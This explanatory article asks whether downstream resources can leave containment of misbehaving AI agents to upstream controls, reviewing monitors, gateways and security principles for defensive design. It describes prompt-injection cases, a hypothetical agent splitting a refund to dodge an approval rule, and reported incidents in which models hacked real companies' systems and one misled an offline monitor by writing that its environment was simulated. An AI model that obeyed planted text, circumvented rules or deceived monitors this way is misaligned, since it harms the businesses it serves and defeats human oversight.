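# Can downstream resources rely on upstream components to contain a misbehaving AI agent?

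## What do upstream, downstream and reliance mean here?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can look up a customer's record, send an email or move money. To do this, the model writes a request, which passes through several other pieces of software before a database, a payment service or a cloud provider's interface carries it out. A rule at any of those points can stop the request, which is sometimes necessary because agents do send requests that nobody authorised.

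The downstream resource is the system that finally carries out an agent's request. Upstream components are everything the request passes through on the way, including the model itself. Containment means keeping the effects of an agent's errors or misconduct within set bounds. Whoever runs a downstream resource has to decide how much containment to leave to the upstream components, and the more they leave, the more they rely on them. Teams can make this decision without much thought. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes company teams that connected monitoring systems to AI assistants with no login check because they considered the connections "internal only".

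Technical papers use "upstream" and "downstream" inconsistently. *GatewayBench* (2026), which evaluates the shared components that many tool calls pass through, calls the tool servers behind those components "upstream", while Kumar and colleagues call the same servers "downstream". Here, the terms follow the direction of the request, which starts upstream at the model and ends downstream at the system that carries it out, such as one that transfers money.

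### The path of one refund

An invented online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Under the shop's two rules, no refund may exceed what the customer paid, and any refund above $100 needs a staff member's approval. The agent issues about 200 refunds on an ordinary day. A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The message goes first to the model, which an AI developer has usually trained and rents out to the shop. The model has more information than any other component on the path: the customer's words, the shop's instructions and any order records it has already looked up. It can ask for a photograph or decline to propose a refund. That restraint is an upstream control, although people who talk about "the agent's safeguards" often mean only the software around the model. A shop owner who thinks "the model would never refund $4,000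 for a lamp" is relying on upstream containment, just as one who trusts a firewall is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the model's training as a first filter. Training reduces the number of bad requests that later components must catch, but its effect is probabilistic, so it cannot guarantee a refusal.

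Suppose the model proposes the refund. Its output is only text that gives the name of a tool, an order number and an amount. The harness, the program that runs the model, turns that text into an action and returns the result. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness holds the record of the conversation and can apply the shop's $100 rule by pausing the tool call until a person approves it. It may come from the AI developer, another software vendor or the shop's own programmers, so its quality varies. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a harness Joshi had built, 11 items passed, 14 failed and 5 were not tested. One of the failed items was about hiding login credentials from the tools the model can use.

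The harness may run its tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to restrict which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The shop, or a hosting company it pays, usually runs the sandbox. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary of what can happen, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. In the lamp example, the sandbox can block a connection to an unknown website, but it doesn't limit the refund amount. If it lets the agent contact the refund tool, it lets through a request for $4,000 as readily as one for $40.

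In a larger company the call then reaches a gateway, a shared component through which many agents' tool calls pass and where the company applies policy. A central platform or security team typically owns it. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. Kumar and colleagues, whose gateway fronts dozens of tool servers, split authorization between two places. The gateway determines whether an identity may reach a tool, and the system behind the tool determines whether that identity may touch particular data. In this design, the gateway can block the marketing department's agent from calling the refund tool, but it does not determine which orders should be refunded.

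The agent's call next reaches the tool server, which translates it into the form the payment service expects. Either the shop or an outside supplier may have written this server. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A caller proves its access with a token, a digital credential that shows what access someone has given it. The token's scope is the set of actions and objects for which it is valid, such as reading orders but not changing them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for checking tokens. These rules are optional for those who implement the protocol, but a server that follows them must confirm that each token was meant for that server alone. It returns error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, which is a failure of authentication, and error 403 if a genuine token's scope is too narrow, which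 is a failure of authorization.

The last component on the path is the payment service, which another company usually runs. It has the original charge, any earlier refunds against it and the total refunded across all the shop's agents that day, a figure that no single conversation contains. It doesn't have the conversation or the photograph of the lamp, so it cannot tell whether the lamp was broken. It may not have the agent's name either, because the protocol forbids a tool server to pass along the token it received. The server instead calls the payment service with a separate credential, often one that belongs to the shop as a whole. The payment service can refuse a refund larger than the payment, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for one.

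Surapani and colleagues find this trade-off along the whole path. The closer a control is to the model, the more context it has but the less power it has to enforce, because a request may reach the resource by another route. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. A control beside the model can block the resulting email, but it can't trace the request to the invitation unless another component records where each piece of text originated. A gateway at the email service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. Refusing the message for the right reason requires the history of the task, while stopping a message that bypassed every other control requires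 a check at the email service itself. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but the same reasoning applies to the lamp with little change.

### Three sources of misbehaviour

A misbehaving agent is one that acts outside what its principal, the person or organisation it works for, has authorised. The definition applies whatever the agent's motive, and the causes vary widely.

The most ordinary cause is a mistake, which requires no attack. The customer has two open orders and the model picks the wrong one, or it misplaces a decimal point and proposes $4,000. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists misread intentions among the main risks of agents, and says the risk grows as people supervise each step less closely.

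Manipulation is the second cause. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its principal. For example, a customer might attach a receipt with a line, invisible to a human reader, that announces a new policy of refunding every order on the account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term agent hijacking when the planted text makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has the access the attacker wants. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who can only alter what the agent reads as the most constrained attacker it considers, but also a highly realistic one.

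In the third case, the agent has understood its task and nobody has tampered with it, yet it does harm in order to finish. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to close complaints quickly, and the agent splits a $300 refund into three payments of $100 to avoid waiting for a staff member. Each payment complies with the letter of the rule. Anthropic calls a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task "recklessness". It uses the word in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Throughout, the models kept working on the exercises they had been set. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) interprets a similar incident at OpenAI the same way, saying the models appeared to be completing their assignments and not pursuing independent goals.

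NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the risks slightly differently. It puts attacks through data, including prompt injection, in one category and uncompromised models that still cause harm in another. It also includes models with deliberately planted backdoors, which the refund examples leave out.

These distinctions matter upstream because the remedies differ. For example, a filter that looks for planted instructions will not catch a misplaced decimal point. The distinctions are almost invisible at the payment service, which receives a well-formed refund request with a valid credential whether the model made a mistake, accepted a forged receipt or rushed to close the complaint.

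### Three degrees of reliance

The people who run the payment service can respond to that request in roughly three ways. The table shows how each would handle a $900 refund for the $40 lamp.

| Degree of reliance | What the payment service does | Result for the $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| No check of its own | Carries out any refund request that reaches it with a working credential | Pays, unless an upstream component stops the request first |
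| Upstream approval that it can verify | Checks for a genuine approval naming this order and this amount | Pays only if an upstream component approved $900 for this order |
| Limits of its own | Compares the request with its own records and caps, whatever upstream has decided | Refuses, because $900 exceeds the original payment |

Almost every real payment service checks a credential. Strictly, that is a check, but a resource that checks only the credential still belongs in the first row. A working credential identifies the caller and the general kind of action it may take. It doesn't show whether anyone considered this refund, so the resource still leaves that decision entirely to upstream components.

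The second row closes part of that gap. The approval has to accompany the request in a form the service can verify, such as a digital signature over the order number and the amount. The service then rejects any request that skipped the approval step or was altered afterwards. It still accepts a request that was wrongly approved, because it checks only whether upstream approved the request, not whether the approval was right.

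In the third row, the service applies rules to facts it holds itself. In an example from Anthropic's account of agents, an agent files travel receipts and the company's expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The model doesn't need to know the cap for this check to work. But such limits can miss improper actions. A $40 refund could meet every numeric limit the payment service has, even though the customer's lamp arrived in perfect condition.

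Existing tool servers vary in a similar way. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of servers that use MCP, found that some perform no authorization checks and treat every call as trustworthy. Many others check once and store the result, so a different agent can then make calls using the first agent's approval. A smaller number tie authorization to the specific caller and require it again when the caller changes. Servers that store the result are hard to classify, because their owners can truthfully say the server checks authorization even though it doesn't do so for most of the calls it handles.

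Gateway designers generally don't ask resources to drop their own checks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that every tool call must pass through, and describes it as an addition to the authorization at the system behind it. This caution is based on two principles of computer security that predate AI agents by decades. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires, so the shop's agent should hold a token that permits refunds and nothing else. Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that if one fails, the others still work. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers the public comments NIST requested on agent security, and reports wide agreement both that such principles still apply and that they need adapting.

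A resource can rely on upstream components to different degrees for different operations. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk: a narrow token and a log entry for low-risk reading, a check at the server or gateway for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from a person for payments, deletions and other actions with serious consequences. The payment service could therefore report an order's status based on a credential alone, require a signed approval for a refund, and refuse any refund above the original charge no matter who signed the approval.

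## What is the case for relying on upstream controls?

The case for relying on upstream controls starts with the principle that a decision should be made where the necessary context is. The payment service can't distinguish a legitimate $40 refund from an illegitimate one, because the customer's message and the photograph of the lamp are only available upstream.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

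Some harm can't be detected from a single request. A resource usually receives one request at a time, while the harness has a record of every call the agent has made.

Suppose the shop's agent also answers questions about deliveries, so it is allowed to read the customer file, which holds names and home addresses. It is also allowed to email the shop's suppliers. A supplier's message includes a planted line asking for the current customer list "for the annual audit", and the agent sends it. The file store receives a token with the right scope and a request for a file that the agent reads dozens of times a day. The email service receives a message to a supplier the shop writes to every week. If either service routinely refused such requests, the agent couldn't do its ordinary work. The harm comes from combining the two calls, and only a component that handled both can connect them.

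Qin, Zhuang and colleagues built a control that tries to make this connection (*AIRGuard*, 2026). It checks each tool call before the call runs and keeps a record of earlier calls, including what each one touched and which piece of content prompted it. When a new call completes a dangerous pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending something over the network, the control can ask the user, isolate the action or block it. It also accepts authorisation only from the user or a trusted policy, so a document may tell the agent that an address belongs to an auditor but can't authorise sending anything there. Under that rule, the agent would not have permission to send the list just because the supplier's planted line gives it a reason to.

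In a test of 91 attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5%. That drop reflects all of AIRGuard's checks together, so it doesn't show how much the ledger contributed. In a separate ablation, putting the same policy in the model's instructions, with no code to enforce it, helped only modestly.

Context can also reduce false refusals. A file store that tried to prevent the leak by itself would have to restrict the customer file, so the agent could no longer tell a customer when a parcel will arrive. On 50 harmless tasks from a second benchmark, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% under AIRGuard, against 52% and 42% under two competing defences. Those defences also work upstream, so having the context doesn't guarantee that a defence will use it well.

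### One policy, checked once

A second argument comes from software design. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "economy of mechanism" among their principles for protecting information, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that flaws in access control rarely show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't attempt forbidden actions. People have to find these flaws by inspecting the code, which they can only do well when there isn't much of it.

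A gateway lets the shop write a rule once, such as a ban on sending customer addresses outside the company. Without a gateway, the shop has to set the rule separately in its email, chat and file-sharing services, each with its own settings and perhaps its own administrator. Sooner or later someone will update the rule in two of them and miss the third. A single policy and a single log are also easier to audit.

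Economy of mechanism doesn't always favour upstream controls, however. A payment service can compare a refund with the original charge in one line of code. There is much more to inspect in a harness, a sandbox and a second model that reviews the agent's actions. The principle supports central control when many resources would otherwise need copies of a complicated rule, but it gives little reason to centralise a rule that one resource can easily apply to its own records.

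Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, went further and argued that duplicate checks do damage. He was writing about routines, which are self-contained pieces of a program that other pieces call. A precondition is something the caller must guarantee before the call. Meyer compares it to a courier's terms, under which the customer promises a parcel of no more than 5 kg and the courier needs no procedure for heavier ones. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, a programmer may put a condition in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, "but never in both". Each redundant test adds software that can go wrong, which then seems to call for further tests.

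Meyer also noticed that the called routine often lacks the context to respond sensibly. A general-purpose list can detect a request for an item when it is empty, but only the calling program has the information to decide what to do next. Similarly, the payment service can refuse a refund that looks odd, but it can't ask the customer for another photograph.

This is probably the best design argument for a resource that doesn't repeat upstream checks, but Meyer attached conditions to it. The contract must be fully spelled out, and it is between "honest parties". Eiffel Software's tutorial repeats the rule and adds that a routine guarantees nothing when a call breaks the precondition. An agent's requests can carry a stranger's instructions, so the owner of a resource can't assume the caller is honest. A payment service that guarantees nothing when a call breaks the precondition may pay out the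 money anyway.

Eiffel also relies on callers less than the slogan suggests. By default, the compiler adds a check of every precondition at the start of the routine, so the test runs there without the programmer having to write it twice. It does this partly because calling programs are often new and full of bugs.

Meyer acknowledged a further problem when several programs run at once. A caller can confirm that a queue has room, and another caller can fill it before the first one adds its item. Similarly, two of the shop's agents could look up the lamp order, find $40 still refundable, and each send a request that looks correct. Once the first refund goes through, the upstream check for the second is out of date, unless one component handles all refunds in order.

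#### Ariane 5

A famous test of this philosophy is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 about 40 seconds into its first flight on June 4, 1996, which cost around $500 million. The guidance software tried to store a number describing the rocket's horizontal motion in a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The conversion raised an error that no part of the program handled, and the onboard computers shut down.

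The engineers had analysed seven variables that might overflow, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80% of capacity. They left the one that later caused the failure unprotected because their analysis showed that it could not grow too large. The analysis was right for Ariane 4, the rocket they had written the software for, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defend the decision to omit the check. They write that if engineers have proved a condition cannot occur, "you are entitled not to check for it." They blame how the project reused the module. The requirement that the number fit into 16 bits appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They argue that if the code had declared it as a precondition, any competent team would have compared it with the new trajectory and found the conflict.

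The obvious reply is that an unchecked assumption destroyed the rocket. A protected conversion would have worked on Ariane 5 even if nobody had remembered the assumption, while a written contract helps only if someone reads it at the right time. A local check therefore helps when the people upstream are wrong about their own system. Detection alone wasn't enough, though. The computer detected the overflow, but the response to it ended the flight, so a limit at the resource also needs a safe way to fail.

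Both readings lead to the same warning for the payment service. Its owner may skip the $100 rule because the shop's harness enforces it. If the shop adds a second agent with a different harness a year later, the guarantee still holds for the first harness but no longer covers every request, and the payment service has no way to detect the change.

### Kairos: holding an action until its purpose is clearer

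Deciding whether an upstream control should block an action is hard when the action could be either the start of an attack or ordinary work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can postpone this decision. The monitor sits at the edge of the sandbox, where the agent's file changes and network requests leave. A control inside the harness covers only the tools that the harness offers, but an agent can write and run a script that opens files and connections without making a tool call. At the sandbox's edge, scripts and tool calls produce the same kinds of file and network operations.

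Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project. A web guide includes an instruction for the agent to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, but this hook steals keys.

1. The agent writes the hook. The monitor puts the change in a staging copy, so the user's real folder stays as it was.
2. The monitor applies the operator's policy. It refuses anything that a rule forbids. It releases an operation if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and the data it carries may go to that destination. It defers everything else, including this hook, which came from an untrusted page.
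3. The agent carries on with the staging copy as though the change had gone through. The monitor can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer to continue, the decision has to come before the request leaves.
4. The agent saves a version of the code. The hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses.
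5. A separate decision-maker, by default another language model, reviews the deferred change with the user's task and the record of what followed. It discards the hook. It may decide only the operations that the policy deferred, and it can't overturn a refusal.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks in which an attacker plants text to take over an agent. In AutoDojo, the attacker also rewrites the text over six rounds to get past the defence.

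| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, with Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The agents in the table ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and each configuration ran once. A further AgentDojo experiment tested false refusals by having the monitor refuse every operation that it would otherwise have deferred. The agent then completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, half as many as with deferral, while attack success stayed about the same. So the security came from the policy, and waiting for more evidence let the agent complete more harmless tasks. Waiting hurt performance on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where later steps often depend on earlier ones.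 With attacks present, the agent completed 37.1% of these tasks under Kairos, against 55.5% undefended.

Kairos offers one guarantee that holds even if the agent is hostile: nothing leaves the sandbox until the monitor releases it. This requires that the sandbox has no other exit and that the monitor and the machine running it are sound. Hempel and colleagues leave sandbox escapes out of their threat model, and they trust the AI model's provider because traffic to the provider passes straight through.

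It is less certain that the monitor releases the right things. It traces a value's origin by matching text, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises the value. The reviewing model also has to read the attacker's text, which may persuade it. The attacks that still worked in AutoDojo targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

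The benchmarks have a gap that matters even more here. They simulate tools inside a program, so the tests fed events to Kairos through an adapter and never exercised the real sandbox boundary. None of the benchmarks builds an attack from individually legitimate steps, so the evidence doesn't cover cases like the leaked customer list, where upstream context should help most.

### Agenra: spending permission before acting

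Kairos has to infer what an operation means from files and network traffic, whereas *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) has the application state the meaning in advance. The paper's example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once.

Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules. The body of the message must come from a tool that selects the public fields, the address must come from a designated directory, and the agent may try to send only once. The agent then works with references to stored results and never handles the values. It reads the report, which the system labels confidential. It runs the selection tool, whose output is labeled public while the report stays confidential. It then looks up Alice in the directory, and the system stores her address.

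When the agent proposes to send the message, Agenra's core retrieves the values behind the references and checks the label, the origin of the body, the recipient and the remaining allowance. If everything passes, the core uses up the allowance before it lets the mail tool run. The allowance stays used even if the send fails, because a mail server can deliver a message and lose the connection before confirming it. A system that restored the allowance could then send the report twice.

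The core is "verified" in that Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove properties of the functions that check live calls. Many of the proofs concern changes to the rules, which are a problem for anyone who relies on a central policy. Suppose a policy lists two permissions in order, the first for one deletion of file B and the second for one deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. Now someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A uses up the first permission, so none remains for B and a task that used to work fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old rules prevented.

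Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test whether Agenra could identify those that keep every existing task working. It certified all 21 that did and none of the others. It also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised its agent's quota from five free messages to ten. But a change can keep existing tasks working and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on Alice's report from one send to two would break no existing task but would permit a second copy.

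The trials with live agents were smaller. Planted instructions led an unguarded agent using the Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to none, as did a simple guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for this one application. Under attack, the Qwen agent delivered the right report in only 5 of 20 runs, with either guard or with none. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

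Agenra depends heavily on the information people give it. If the selection tool leaves a secret in its output, the core will still label the result public. In one test, the declaration for a batch-deletion tool listed fewer deletions than the tool performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, and they assume that calls arrive one at a time. That Python layer doesn't isolate arbitrary code, so an agent that could run its own Python beside it might get around the checks. Kairos covers such scripts but represents the meaning of each operation much less precisely.

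### Would existing safeguards have stopped real incidents?

Benchmarks use attacks that researchers invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have evidence from real incidents in 2026, when their agents broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The tests lacked many of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so both companies could ask what those safeguards would have done.

OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it compared the simple instructions it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of Codex, its coding agent. The Codex setup could lower this tendency to "less than one-percent relative to baseline", which most naturally means a reduction of more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for upstream controls that mostly steer the model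 rather than physically block it.

A hundredfold reduction still leaves some compromises, though. If the baseline were one run in ten, one in a thousand would remain compromised, and a company with 10,000 runs a day would see about ten compromises daily. The experiment also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the reduction.

OpenAI reports good results for two other safeguards. Codex can have a second model review tool calls that need extra permissions, and in preliminary experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, a hosting company. But an alert helps only if people act on it, and staff who investigated a warning about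 earlier activity in the same environment advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

Anthropic published more detailed results from replaying three incidents through safeguards it had built for other purposes. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
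| Classifiers that block hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which reviews each action before it runs | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% of actions | Denies 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since they reacted to the instructions, probably because these openly described a hacking exercise. They would have ended the session before the agent did anything. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But security testers have to turn off a control that stops every hacking exercise, which is why the classifiers weren't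 running.

Auto mode's 7% has a similar explanation. It had instructions not to block legitimate security exercises, and the research model's attack looked like one. An agent can also try something else after auto mode blocks an action. In a limited set of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which auto mode also blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack.

The offline monitor's failure is the most troubling one for the argument from context. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which is itself a language model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. The extra context had made the monitor worse because the agent being monitored had written it. But removing the reasoning won't work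 in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model described the harm it had caused.

Anthropic says its newer monitors, built to block sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably catch these behaviours. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the test, and the next failure may look different.

### When reliance is justified

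The owner of a payment service can reasonably leave a particular check to an upstream component if four conditions hold.

Every path to the resource must pass through the control, a requirement called complete mediation. Kairos meets it for one sandbox, but the payment service may also accept refunds from a staff website and an overnight program outside that sandbox. The owner needs a list of every working credential and every route on which someone can use it. The control also has to be switched on, including during tests, which may run without the safeguards used in production.

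The agent must be unable to alter the control. Running the monitor outside the agent's machine, as Kairos does, helps but isn't sufficient. Mythos 5's reasoning changed the verdict of Anthropic's offline monitor, even though the model never touched the monitor's code. A control that reads what the agent writes therefore needs testing against agents that write persuasively.

Someone must also state the guarantee and test it under the conditions in which the resource will depend on it. An engineer can try to break the guarantee "The gateway forwards no refund above $100 without a staff member's approval", but "The gateway handles refunds" is too vague to test. Engineers should repeat the test whenever the shop changes the model, the harness or the policy. The Ariane engineers' guarantee was correct at first, but they had no reliable way of finding out that it no longer held.

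Finally, the guarantee has to cover what the resource needs. Kairos can ensure that no refund request leaves the sandbox before the monitor releases it, but this doesn't show that the amount is right. Agenra can limit an agent to one refund per task, including failed attempts. The shop's agent issues about 200 refunds a day, and if each is a separate task, that limit would allow 200 wrong refunds a day.

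## Why do engineers give each component its own limits?

A guarantee about an upstream control can be true on the day a shop connects its agent and false six months later. Engineers who can't rule that out often give each component a limit that still works when the others fail. Three principles from computer security and networking support this habit, although each supports it less fully than it first seems to. The habit has also been tested in practice in medicine and finance, with considerable losses.

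### Complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers access while a system is starting up, recovering from a crash or undergoing maintenance, when the usual checks may not be running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify who sent each request.

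They were particularly suspicious of making a system faster by storing the result of a caller's permission check and skipping the next check. The stored result becomes wrong as soon as someone withdraws the caller's permission. If the shop's staff notice a run of bad refunds and revoke the agent's permission at 2 p.m., a payment service that stored the morning's approval will keep paying refunds. Many of the tool servers in the study of MCP authorization have a similar weakness.

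However, complete mediation doesn't specify where the check should be. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard. A gateway can be that guard only if every route to the payment service passes through it. A check at the payment service covers even forgotten routes, because refunds happen there.

The principle also concerns what a component is authorized to do, which is a narrower question than whether its actions are correct. An agent with permission to issue refunds can send $4,000 as well as $40 unless the permission limits the amount.

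Three other principles in the same paper bear on whether the payment service needs a limit of its own:

- **Separation of privilege** means requiring two keys, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. A refund that needs both the gateway's approval and the payment service's has this property, provided that the same administrator doesn't control both.
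- **Fail-safe defaults** means listing what callers may do and refusing everything else. If the list is too short, it blocks legitimate work and someone soon complains. A list of forbidden actions that is too short lets bad requests through, and nobody may notice. Filters that look for suspicious requests have this second weakness.
- **Least common mechanism** means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on. A shared component has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one, and a mistake in it can harm them all.

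The last of these counts against a shared gateway, while economy of mechanism counts in its favour. Saltzer and Schroeder don't rank the two. They present their principles as warnings, so a design that violates one needs careful review but isn't necessarily wrong.

### The end-to-end argument

The second principle comes from the question of how much a computer network should do to get data across safely. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can be completed only with knowledge that the applications at either end have. The network can provide a partial version of these functions, which may improve performance, but the applications still have to do the job themselves.

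Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may misread the file, a program may make a mistake while copying it, the network may lose or alter part of it, or either computer may crash halfway through. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers. Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend a check on the whole job:

1. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. This is a short number calculated from the contents, which will almost certainly change if the contents do.
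2. After the transfer, computer B reads its new copy back from its own disk and calculates the checksum again.
3. B sends the result to A, which compares it with the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again.

The check works wherever the damage occurred, including places the designer never considered.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a network that joined several local networks through gateways, which were computers that passed data from one network to the next. Each hop between gateways had a checksum, so the programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and it damaged an operating system's source files as people repeatedly sent them through it. The owners had to compare the files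 by hand with old printed listings. The checksums had worked as designed, but the programmers had assumed they guaranteed more than they did.

Saltzer and colleagues still saw a use for earlier checks. If a network loses one message in every hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. With only a final check, the computers would resend long files over and over. A modest effort to make the network more reliable avoids most of that work, and the network doesn't have to be perfect because the final check still catches the remaining losses. Upstream controls on agents can help in the same way. A harness that catches most oversized refunds leaves the payment service with fewer requests to refuse and saves the shop's customers from waiting.

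The paper's discussion of duplicates may be its most useful part for refunds. A network can discard a message that it has accidentally delivered twice, but if an application gets no reply and sends a new request, the network can't recognise the duplicate because the two messages look different. If the shop's agent loses its connection after requesting a $40 refund and asks again, the gateway may treat both as ordinary requests. The payment service has a record of the first refund, so it can refuse the second.

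#### Which end has the knowledge?

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn designers to identify the ends carefully, so it doesn't imply that all checks belong at the resource. They compare a live phone call with a recorded voice message. In a live call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so short delays do more harm than a little noise. Someone playing back a recording can't ask, so accuracy matters more. The right design for carrying the same sound therefore depends on what the people at the ends can do.

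In a refund, which party counts as the end depends on the question. The payment service is the end for questions about its own records, while the customer and the shop are the ends for whether the lamp arrived broken. The argument therefore equally supports a limit at the payment service based on its own data and a check of the user's intent upstream. A payment service that tried to judge intent would, like the MIT network, offer an incomplete version of a function that someone else has to perform anyway.

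The file transfer also differs because both computers work toward a correct copy and the dangers are accidents, while a misbehaving agent may be working against the people at the other end. Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should encrypt their own messages, but that a network may also encrypt all traffic so that "a misbehaving user or application program" can't deliberately leak information. They treat this as a separate requirement and conclude that neither mechanism meets both. In the refund example, a sandbox can stop the agent from sending customer addresses to a stranger, but the payment service can't.

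### Zero trust

Many organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the office network and give broad access to anyone who had logged in inside it. An attacker who got past the edge could then move from system to system with little resistance. Zero trust, a term the analyst John Kindervag coined, is a response to this problem. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, tells designers to assume that an attacker is already inside and to grant no trust because of a request's place on the network. The company teams that left out login checks on "internal only" connections were trusting requests for that reason.

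Rose and colleagues call the area behind a security checkpoint an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area. Passengers pass through one checkpoint and then mix freely, all with the same level of trust. The checkpoint can't apply any further rules to what they do beyond it. Rose and colleagues recommend making the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. If the shop's only check is at its gateway, the zone includes the tool server and everything else between the gateway and the payment service. A check at the payment service leaves almost nothing in the zone.

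This does not go as far as requiring each resource to have its own independent limits, because a resource can have its own enforcement point and still depend on decisions made elsewhere. Rose and colleagues separate the component that decides whether to allow access from the one that enforces the decision. The enforcement point may be right in front of the payment service while a central policy engine makes the decisions for the whole company. Misconfiguring it can open many resources at once, and an outage of the engine can stop the business.

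Zero trust is also less strict than complete mediation about when access is checked. Rose and colleagues recommend granting access for a session, based on a check that may have happened only "sometime recently". An agent might send dozens of requests within that session. They also recommend continual monitoring, with fresh checks when behaviour looks unusual, but someone has to decide what counts as unusual.

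An attacker with valid credentials is harder to stop. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database. Their best answer is to compare requests with past behaviour. If the employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, the system can send an alert when the number passes 100. This would catch a manipulated agent that suddenly tried to refund every order, but not one that gave a dishonest customer a single $40 refund among the day's 200 refunds.

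Zero trust helps least between separate companies. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outside customers, and can do only a little more with registered ones. A company can inspect its employees' laptops before letting them connect, but a payment service with thousands of shops as customers generally can't inspect each shop's harness, model and sandbox. The service therefore can't confirm that upstream limits exist, which is a good reason to keep its own.

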